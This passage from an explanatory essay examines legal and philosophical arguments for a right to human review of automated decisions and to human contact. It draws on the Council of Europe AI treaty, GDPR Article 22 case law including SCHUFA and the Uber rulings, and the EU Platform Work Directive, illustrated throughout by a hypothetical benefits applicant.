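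Amoroso then looks for an obligation outside the treaty. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states have *positive obligations*, meaning duties to act and not just to refrain from violations. In cases on dangerous industries and environmental hazards, for example, it has required governments to regulate foreseeable risks. Amoroso extends this reasoning to AI. He argues that AI systems that help decide about people's rights make unpredictable errors, while humans make different kinds of errors because they understand what a decision means for the person concerned. A human can therefore catch mistakes that another automated check would miss. If no technical safeguard can replace this human check, he argues, a state that must control the risk must also require human oversight. *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (Amoroso, 2026) repeats this analysis.

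The duty to regulate risk is well established, but the argument also depends on human oversight being irreplaceable, a claim Amoroso limits to the present and the foreseeable future. A government could reply that thorough testing, a second program that checks the first and an appeal to a court would together protect people as well as an officer would. The claim also holds only if overseers catch the errors in practice, which is an empirical question. Amoroso cites no judgment in which the Court has required human review of an AI decision.

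The explanatory report mentions the human reviewer's competence, training and authority. Amoroso adds a condition the report does not mention: the organisation must not punish people for disagreeing with the system. He cites research linking time pressure and deference to superiors with a reluctance to override AI.

Even if the argument succeeds, it restores only one of the two lost safeguards. It justifies human involvement as a way to correct errors, so it supports review by an officer who can change Ana's refusal, but not a right simply to talk to a person. A right to contact would need a different basis in the treaty, perhaps Article 7 on human dignity and individual autonomy. The explanatory report's commentary on that article warns against reducing people to "mere data points", but does not mention a right to speak to anyone.

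### Why the negotiators removed the two safeguards

The drafts show when the wording changed, but not who asked for the changes or why. The drafting group met in private, and the public documents from the full committee's sessions do not give the states' positions. Amoroso calls the closed meetings a departure from normal Council of Europe practice. Stoyanova disagrees, noting that in the 1960s the organisation had already rejected a proposal to publish negotiating positions. They may be addressing different issues, since critics objected in particular to the exclusion of civil society groups from the drafting.

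The most common explanation is pressure from the United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, along with Canada, Japan, Israel and others. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics he cites say European governments accepted a weaker text to win signatures from outside Europe and present the treaty as global. This is plausible, and all four of those countries later signed. But it rests on press reports and commentary, and the news article Amoroso cites for the American position dates from 2024, after the right to review had already been removed from the published drafts.

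The footnotes of 2021 point to another possible cause. Estonia, a member state, had questioned the basis of a right to contact, Canada had urged caution about rights specific to AI, and the data protection expert had advised against new rights without a solid basis in human rights law. The explanatory report's assurance that the treaty creates no new human rights is very close to what they wanted, but it is an inference that the same objections decided the matter two years later. Canada objected to an international right and may not have opposed review itself. Its own suggestions in 2021 had included letting a person review some AI decisions, as a safeguard that states could choose to adopt.

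The type of treaty probably mattered too. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states much freedom in how to apply them, whereas an ordinary convention can give individuals specific rights. CAHAI had noted in its feasibility study that states would be more willing to join a framework convention. However, the first two drafts had "Framework" in their titles, in square brackets, and still contained a right to human review, so the form did not make the deletion inevitable. Stoyanova cautions that general wording need not mean weak obligations, because courts can interpret the treaty's principles in light of human rights law.

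### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 in October 2026. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name.

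Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and it is not yet in force. According to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards those three. If the four remaining ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

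The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, which would include a contractor that ran the benefits program for Ana's city. Each party must decide whether to apply the treaty's principles to other private firms or take other suitable measures. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act, so a complaint about a bank's program would depend on that law and other EU rules.

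## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision and to human contact

In 2021 Estonia's representative asked what a right to human contact would be based on, and the treaty's drafters had no good answer. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed dignity, responsibility, discretion and the value of being heard as grounds. They developed most of these to defend a right to a human decision. Under some of the arguments, Ana would be entitled to an officer who can overturn the decision to refuse her, but under others she would be entitled only to someone to talk to.

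A right to a human decision is hard to define. The American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people shape every automated decision, because engineers choose the type of model, the data and the labels. If any human involvement were enough, Ana's refusal would already be a human decision. Huq concludes that the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the particular case, either after the system has done so or in its place. In practice, this mostly means human review.

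### Dignity

The argument from dignity holds that people are entitled to be treated as persons and not as objects, and that a machine cannot treat them this way because it processes data about them without understanding that they are persons. On this view, a city wrongs Ana by letting a program decide alone, even if the program gets her income right. The European Group on Ethics made much the same argument in 2018.

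In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that someone who can decide another person's fate stands above that person, so an automated decision may suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above people. A chance to challenge the decision before a human would reaffirm the applicant's standing. But the program in Ana's city has no rank. The council bought it and can switch it off, so people still hold the power over her. Shany's point therefore depends on how applicants experience the decision, which may vary from person to person.

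Huq doubts that dignity is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. An interview at a benefits office can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines the applicant's failings and may dislike her. With an impersonal program, she avoids this. Ana might well prefer not to explain her debts to an officer who lives on her street. This is a strong objection to making everyone face an official, but a weaker objection to a right that Ana can choose not to use.

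Another version of the argument is that machines judge people by the groups they resemble. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), objects to receiving "a report about people like me" instead of a judgement about her own case. Huq replies that officials generalise too, and that a program can use individual facts, as the program in Ana's city does with her own bank records.

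Huq accepts that statistics are a poor basis for blame, and gives the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend sees that the screen is blue, while the owner, who is out, believes it is blue because of the odds. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. Suppose the city accused Ana of hiding income because nine in ten applicants with her profile do so. The accusation would not depend on anything she had done, so honesty would not protect her. Huq treats this as a loss of deterrence, which is the state's concern and no basis for an individual right. That seems too quick, because Ana has her own interest in not being punished for what other people do.

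### Responsibility

Susienka's main argument is that a human must make grave decisions about people, even if a machine would always agree with human experts. Judges have duties to defendants, and doctors to patients, because of their roles. Respect for the person concerned requires someone in such a role to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, by endorsing it for this individual and understanding what it will do to her life. Susienka argues that AI cannot do this. Susienka distinguishes this from accountability for mistakes, since someone should bear the weight of a correct decision too.

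The argument is most convincing where a relationship already exists. A patient whose doctor only reads out a program's verdict loses something, even if the verdict is right, but Ana has no such relationship with the benefits office. Putting a human in the process is also not enough, because an officer who confirms three hundred refusals in a morning takes little moral responsibility for them. Susienka recognises this problem. She expects people with the power to override decisions to use it rarely, and fears that they will mainly take the blame.

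If responsibility means only that somebody must answer for the result, the city could name an official who answers for the whole program. This would help Ana if she sued. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, explains that such responsibility is hard to establish because many companies may contribute to a system that behaves unpredictably, and a victim who cannot identify the responsible person may lose an effective remedy. But this difficulty is a more direct argument for clear liability rules than for a human decision in every serious case.

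Susienka also argues that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. Officials lose practice in moral judgement, and citizens stop feeling responsible for what their institutions do. Applying a law to individuals also keeps open the question of whether the law is good. An officer who had to refuse forty families over back payments, for example, might tell the council that its rule was wrong. Susienka offers no measurements to support this forecast about institutions. However, she accepts that people from groups that courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily deny them one.

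### Discretion and mercy

Nobody can foresee every case when writing rules, so a rule sometimes produces a result that its writers would not have wanted. According to the argument from discretion, only a person can notice this and depart from the rule, so serious decisions should remain open to human judgement. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automation can change the decision itself, because it gives more weight to what an organisation can count than to what it cannot. In Ana's case, a program that has only the amount and date of a payment cannot distinguish overdue wages from a pay rise.

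Huq answers that many laws deliberately fix which facts matter. A driver's explanation is irrelevant to a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, but it can matter under an order to drive reasonably. If the city's rule counts all money received in March, an officer must refuse Ana too. If the rule counts normal monthly income, the program is applying it wrongly, and the city should fix it for everyone. But the city may only learn of the fault through a complaint like Ana's, and Huq accepts that individual reviews can help to diagnose problems in a system.

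A person who asks for mercy admits that the rule applies and asks the official not to enforce it. Huq argues that nobody has a right to mercy, since it is by definition something an official may withhold. This argument rules out a right to a merciful result, but it does not clearly rule out a right to have someone consider the request. A prisoner, for example, may have a right to apply for a pardon without a right to receive one.

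Human discretion may also be more mechanical than its defenders think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. However, a model can fit most cases well and still miss the unusual ones, where discretion is meant to help. The article itself mentions possible data errors and unusual cases as reasons to let a human override an algorithm.

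Huq objects to a right to a human decision in high-volume work such as welfare claims and bail, where he thinks prediction works. But he considers machines unsuitable for decisions with a moral component, for questions of cause, and for matters where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict. These categories cover much of what courts do.

### Being heard

Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. When Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance, an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when, in O'Neil's words, "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. The argument from being heard generalises from such cases, holding that the affected person often has information that the system lacks, and that a fair procedure must let her tell someone who can act on it.

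Huq objects that a policy should be judged by all its results, including those for people who appeal without good reason. Suppose, for example, that the city's program refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 200 people who ask for a review, 40 were wrongly refused and 160 rightly. If the reviewers judge 80% of each group correctly, they overturn 32 wrong refusals but also 32 correct ones, so there are still 100 errors. If they judge 90% correctly, they overturn 36 wrong refusals and 16 correct ones, which leaves 80 errors. Review reduces the total only when reviewers overturn more wrong refusals than correct ones, which is difficult when most people who appeal have no case.

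However, the kind of error matters as well as the total. Ana may lose her flat if she is wrongly refused, while a wrongful grant costs the city some money, so a city could reasonably accept several wrongful grants to prevent one wrongful refusal. Huq answers that wrongful grants have victims too, because the money could have gone to someone in need. This is true if the budget is fixed and applicants compete for it, but less clear if everyone who qualifies receives the benefit.

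Huq's main example of human judgement doing harm comes from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. This is a serious warning about discretion, but an imperfect comparison with Ana's review, because the judges were setting every sentence rather than reconsidering the cases of people who asked. Studies of reviewers who override a program's result are a fairer comparison, and Huq cites several in which the reviewers made predictions less accurate.

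Some people value a hearing even when it does not change the outcome. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links feeling heard with greater willingness to obey the law, though Huq notes that other scholars have challenged the evidence. Huq is not persuaded that the state owes everyone personal participation. He observes that defendants in criminal trials mostly speak through lawyers and must follow strict formalities when they represent themselves.

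### A right to a better machine

Huq proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", although Susienka cites him as an advocate of the former. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details to later work. Regulators and courts would enforce the right by examining a program's code and testing how it behaves in use. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the proposal and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

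One clear advantage of the proposal over individual review is that it also helps applicants who would never have complained. If an audit finds that the city's program counts back payments as wages, correcting the error helps every applicant. Huq fears that spending money on individual cases will delay such corrections.

But a well-calibrated program still makes mistakes, and Huq says that an error does not by itself wrong anyone. He compares this to criminal courts, which accept that some innocent people will be convicted. The comparison supports him less than it appears to, because a convicted person can usually appeal. Ana would also struggle to use the right Huq proposes. She can show an officer her payslip, but she has no way to inspect training data, and an audit that finishes next year would come too late to help with this month's rent. The city could provide both audits of the program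 and human review for people whose cases it gets wrong.

Huq's case rests in important part on the claim that human officials are opaque and biased. Nobody can observe an officer's reasoning directly, and the reasons given in a letter may not be the real ones. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm. Returning decisions to humans does not remove bias and may add more errors. Susienka replies that software hides human choices behind an appearance of objectivity. For example, a bank may set its program to avoid every risky borrower and so turn away many reliable ones. She also cites COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, which more often wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk. Its maker disputes much of the criticism.

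These points largely cancel out as arguments about whether a human or a machine should decide first. They matter less to review, which adds a second judgement of a different kind. But Solove and Matsumi, who oppose handing such decisions to machines, warn that people often perform badly when they check an algorithm's output.

### Who pays and who benefits

Every review takes an officer's time, so other applicants may wait longer. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who argued that at some point a further safeguard costs more than it is worth to the people it protects. The objection also applies to human contact, since a helpline needs staff whether or not they can change a decision.

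A human option may also favour people who are already advantaged. Huq thinks wealth, knowledge and social class are likely to predict who appeals. In a shorter essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines an algorithm that grades students. If mostly wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved, and human reviewers raise the grades, grading becomes less accurate and less fair. Huq is predicting who will appeal, and does not measure it in either piece.

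The best reply to the objection that a right to review favours confident applicants is to change how people get a review. If a city sends every refusal to an officer, applicants do not need the confidence to complain, but the city pays for many more reviews. A right to human contact may favour less confident applicants, because people who cannot manage an online form need a person at a counter more than confident applicants do. Removing the counter to save money would therefore hurt them most. Whether the counter helps them in practice depends on opening hours, queues and languages.

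### Contact without a decision

Ana's payslip gives her a reason to demand a review, but not necessarily a conversation. Exercising discretion and taking responsibility also require power over the outcome, which a helpline worker may not have. A right to human contact alone needs a separate defence, and Shany gives the fullest one.

He starts with situations in which a machine might not decide anything, such as nursing, teaching and customer service. Human company can offer empathy, solidarity, humour and friendship. He connects these with dignity, which requires treating each person's well-being as valuable. For some people, dealing only with machines may be dehumanising and even a form of social deprivation.

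Shany's second argument starts from the existing duty in European law to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. He suggests that this knowledge might be "meaningless" if people can't act on it. The right to know therefore supports a right, at least in some circumstances, to refuse to deal with the system and ask for a human.

The step is weaker than it first appears, because people can use the knowledge that they are talking to a chatbot in other ways. Ana can check its answer elsewhere, keep private details to herself or complain to the council. A shopper can go to a different shop. But Ana cannot apply to a different city for her housing benefit, and if she can only reach her own city through the same chatbot, knowing that it is a chatbot helps her little. Shany's argument is therefore strongest for public services and other services that people cannot avoid.

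*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) makes a different case against chatbots that behave like people. Respect between persons is mutual, with each recognising the other's authority to make moral demands. A chatbot cannot return this recognition, so users who treat it as a person compromise their own dignity. The argument gives a city a reason to avoid chatbots that imitate people, but not necessarily to hire staff, since a plain web form would also avoid the problem.

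Shany excludes trivial interactions, such as film recommendations, from a right to human interaction. He accepts that many people may prefer machines and states that not every preference deserves to become a right. He also concedes that the right does not yet have broad political support. His 2025 paper concentrates on sensitive areas, including medical and psychological treatment, education, child-rearing and the care of old or disabled people, where he suggests nobody should have to accept a service provided only by AI. In the same paper, he recognises the opposite claim, that patients or benefit applicants may have good reason to insist on AI where it works better than people.

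Huq thinks the wish for a human to talk to may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that children now growing up may not share it. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Shany partly agrees about the future, and ties the value of human contact to a "transitional phase" in which people still regard it as normal. They disagree about whether a need that may fade can support a right today. Shany's position is stronger, because law often protects people against the conditions they live in now. He cites the right to a healthy environment, recently recognised in response to the climate crisis.

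### Studies of public preference

Surveys can test the claim that people want humans to decide, though they cannot establish a right. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports a survey of nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred a human to an algorithm. A short description of the human's expertise increased that majority by only 3 percentage points, while one of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11. Among people with good past experiences of algorithms, the preference tended to reverse once they had the description of the data.

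*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) found American consumers more favourable to machines. The researchers assigned each participant a human or an algorithm, varied details such as accuracy, speed and cost, and let the participant switch. According to the summary in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, 52.2% chose the algorithm overall, and the choice depended on how the algorithm performed. People therefore do not reliably keep preferring a human when shown that the machine does better, though the preference may last longer when the stakes are high.

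Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which people tended to prefer an algorithm as the decision-maker but were happier with the decisions humans made.

The study closest to Ana's situation is *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about welfare decisions. Participants in Britain rated whom they would prefer to decide, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When the two were equally fast and accurate, the average was 45.4, a slight preference for the human. Participants would accept about five percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week that AI saved. The study did not include an AI program that was more accurate than the public servant.

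Telling British participants that they could ask for redress made no statistically significant difference to their choices. Redress may still matter, since people may not value an appeal until they need one. In both countries, benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about six points on the scale. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, even when paid for accurate guesses. If Ana's council consulted only the general public, it would probably underestimate how much applicants like her want a human to decide.

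## EU data protection and platform work law on decisions made without a person

The main European limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions about individuals in which no human takes a meaningful part. Unlike the policy documents of 2017 to 2023, it would give Ana a claim she could take to court. The idea behind it is much older than AI policy and began with a dispute about government files.

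### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link the French state's files on individuals through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

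Article 2 would probably not have helped Ana, because it applied only to assessments of behaviour. The city's program adds up her income and does not assess her behaviour.

Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019) that by 1990 the European Commission feared differing national laws would hinder the EU's internal market. It proposed a common directive, which the EU adopted in 1995. Article 15 adopted the French idea of restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. The Commission had defended this idea in 1992, arguing that a computer's result looks objective and beyond dispute, so an official may give it too much weight and stop taking responsibility.

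Article 15 of the Directive covered decisions based only on automated processing meant to evaluate someone's personal qualities, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The only safeguard it named was a chance to put one's point of view, though national laws could add others. According to Hoofnagle and colleagues, few companies complied with the Directive, because its fines were so low. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, raised the maximum fine for violating Article 22 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

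Article 9 of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's 2018 revision of its data protection treaty, contains a shorter rule. The final text kept the draft's duty to consider the affected person's views. It also gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing. States can authorise exceptions by law if they provide safeguards. The revision needs 38 ratifications to take effect.

### When Article 22 applies

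Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's national data protection regulators gave the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, so Ana clearly meets this condition. To judge whether other effects are similarly significant, the regulators consider how strongly and for how long a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, and whether it excludes them from something. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A place at the bottom of the city's queue is a harder case, because Ana would have to show how four months of waiting would affect her.

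Unlike the 1995 Data Protection Directive, Article 22 of the GDPR does not require that the processing evaluate anyone's personal qualities. It can therefore cover a program that only follows fixed rules, which the Council of Europe's AI treaty probably does not cover.

Lawyers long disagreed about what the GDPR means by a "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision. If it works like a right to object, a city may let a program refuse applicants until one of them complains. If it is a prohibition, the city breaks the law with the first refusal, even if nobody complains. Data protection regulators read it as a prohibition in their guidelines, and the EU's highest court has since agreed.

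The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a company cannot use the contract exception if it could reach the same goal by less intrusive means. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need a program to remove the irrelevant ones.

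Ana's city has no contract with her, and it could hardly rely on her consent, since someone who needs help with the rent can't freely refuse. It would therefore need a statute authorizing the automated decision. If the program used data about her health or ethnic origin, the city would also need either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

When an automated decision is permitted under the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court has held that a statute authorising automated decisions must provide the same minimum safeguards. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and can extend this by two months in complicated cases, so a tenant in arrears could wait three months for a response.

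These are rights to review. Article 22 does not give Ana a right to talk to the person who intervenes, so the city could handle the whole matter in writing.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused credit to a consumer, OQ, because of a SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ then asked for information about the logic behind the score and for data to be erased. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and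 that the lenders made the decisions.

OQ complained unsuccessfully to the regulator in the state of Hesse, then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

The CJEU held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank might avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign it, while the agency would avoid it because it had only done preparatory work. Nor could the bank explain the score, since it did not know how the agency had calculated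 it. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, as well as the lender, must comply with Article 22.

The Court also settled the older dispute about the right to object. It held that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", in the words of A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, so individuals do not have to invoke it. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether the German law on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice, though it expressed serious doubts.

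The judgment covers some decisions that a human formally makes. Suppose Ana's city bought its income estimates from a contractor and had an officer sign every letter. If the officer refused 98 of every 100 applicants whom the contractor put above the limit, Ana could argue that the contractor's estimate was the real decision. She could not argue this if the officer read the files and granted 40 of every 100 such claims. The Court gave no percentage, so cases between these two remain open. It also reasoned from a case in which the agency and the lender were separate, so a city that ran its own program could try to argue that the judgment does not apply to it. That would be an odd result, because Ana's position would be the same.

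### What an organisation must explain

People who do not know what an automated system got wrong can do little to contest its decision, so the GDPR requires organisations that make automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of that phrase remained uncertain until the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances too weak. The Austrian regulator ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrets and lost in court, but CK still received no useful explanation. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined to. The court that heard CK's next appeal asked the CJEU how much an agency has to disclose.

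According to the CJEU, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form that lets the person understand which of her data the system used and how. A formula or a technical description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that an organisation might tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In Ana's case, the city could write that the program had put her March income at €2,500 and would have granted the claim at anything below €1,900. She would then see the problem and could check the figure against her payslip.

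The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold trade secrets from a customer must show them to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in the individual case. A national law may not exclude all trade secrets from the customer's right of access in advance. The affected person therefore depends on an official who can see information she cannot, but the company no longer makes the final decision about what to disclose.

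### The token human

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer takes a real part in the decision, the prohibition and its safeguards no longer apply, and the organisation may no longer owe an explanation of the logic under the same provision. An organisation can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a human at the end of the process, but whether this helps the applicant depends on what that human does. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observes that fully and partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination, because people who lack time, context or skill may "rubber stamp" what the computer proposes.

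EU data protection regulators warned in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply the program's results. They require someone with the authority to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. They also want organisations to record, when they assess a system's risks, how far and at what stage a human takes part. The British ICO likewise requires someone with the authority to change the decision, although the UK has since replaced Article 22 with a looser rule.

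This test is sensible, but very hard for an outsider to apply. Ana receives a letter with an officer's name on it, but she cannot see whether he spent twenty minutes or four seconds on her file, or whether anyone in the office has ever reversed a refusal. Most people who have obtained such facts have been drivers backed by a union and a lawyer.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because the companies ran their European business from the Netherlands. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers denied the accusations and argued that their dismissals were automated. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated each case before any account was permanently closed.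 A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021.

The court of appeal held that Uber's deactivations of drivers came under Article 22 of the GDPR and that the company had to explain them. Uber had to show that its staff had a real influence on the outcome, but the court found that their role had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what the employees knew or how they were qualified to judge the cases, and it had sent the drivers standard messages without giving them a proper hearing.

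The drivers also wanted to know how the software distributed work. Missing one fare matters little, but the software makes that decision thousands of times a year and in effect determines what a driver earns. The court treated Uber's allocation of rides and setting of fares as automated decisions with a significant effect. In the case against Ola, it treated the fraud scores and earnings profiles that influenced who received which jobs the same way. Both companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the court rejected that argument for most of the information.

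The Uber ruling is important because the court expected Uber to show that its investigators were meaningfully involved. The drivers could not have shown that the investigators were inattentive. Uber said nothing about its own staff, and this counted against it. If somebody sued a city over three hundred refusals made in one morning, the city would face the same difficulty defending them.

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, CNIL, describes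 a "complete absence of human intervention" and considers the effect on drivers significant because they can earn nothing on the platform while their accounts are blocked.

Uber disputes important parts of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one kind of deactivation, so it is little help in estimating how many drivers lost income for a few days over a suspected detour. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, not the number of drivers.

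Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The authority found that the company had stopped the violations. The drivers complained in 2020, and the fine does not compensate them for their lost income. According to Sterling, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action to seek that compensation.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive for them on 14 October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Its best-known provision presumes that a platform which controls people's work is their employer, unless the platform proves otherwise. A separate chapter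 contains the rules on software, which are not limited to decisions made "solely" by automated means. Most of these rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

That chapter covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting the people who do the work. This includes a program that only recommends suspending a rider, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve the suspension as a formality.

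Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to monitor how individual automated decisions affect people and to evaluate this at least every two years, involving workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it. Amoroso argued for the same protection in his reading of the AI treaty, which does not mention it. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that may include changing the system or switching it off.

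Under the same article, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the person as much. The Directive provides no exception to this rule for consent or contractual necessity, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR allows an organisation to automate even a dismissal if one of that article's exceptions applies.

Article 11 gives workers rights of their own. Suppose a meal delivery app suspends Ana, a courier, because her phone's location jumped across town. The platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She is also entitled to an explanation and to a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing, with adequate grounds, within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights,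 the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, compensate her.

The contact person is the closest these laws come to the right that van Est and Gerritsen proposed in 2017, though for a very different setting. Ana can tell this person that her phone often loses its signal near the station. The platform must give the contact person the training and authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but somebody else may decide the review. The lawmakers provided for contact and review separately in the same article, whereas most European texts had treated one as a substitute for the other or left one out.

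One weakness of the Directive is that it reserves suspensions for a human being without saying how much that person has to look at. If an employee approved one suspension every few seconds, a court would have to use the Directive's other requirements, or a ruling like Amsterdam's, to find the review inadequate. The two-week deadline for answering a request for review is much shorter than the GDPR's month, but the worker may still have no income during that time, since the request does not by itself reopen the account. The Directive also lets software decide who gets the next order. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of these decisions, but could hardly do so for each order.

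Some evidence suggests that wrong deactivations are common enough to matter. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and Texas has no such law. The results also don't show how many of the other deactivations were justified, because some workers will not have complained.

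Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, expect the stricter requirements for automated systems to be difficult for employers in some countries. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, see a problem for workers in German food delivery, where many riders work for subcontractors and not for the platform whose app directs them. Bronowicka and Kocher would like the law to prohibit this. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which Germany's states take part in legislation, also favours direct employment, which would at least let riders know whom to contact when they dispute a suspension.

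### Four countries met the deadline

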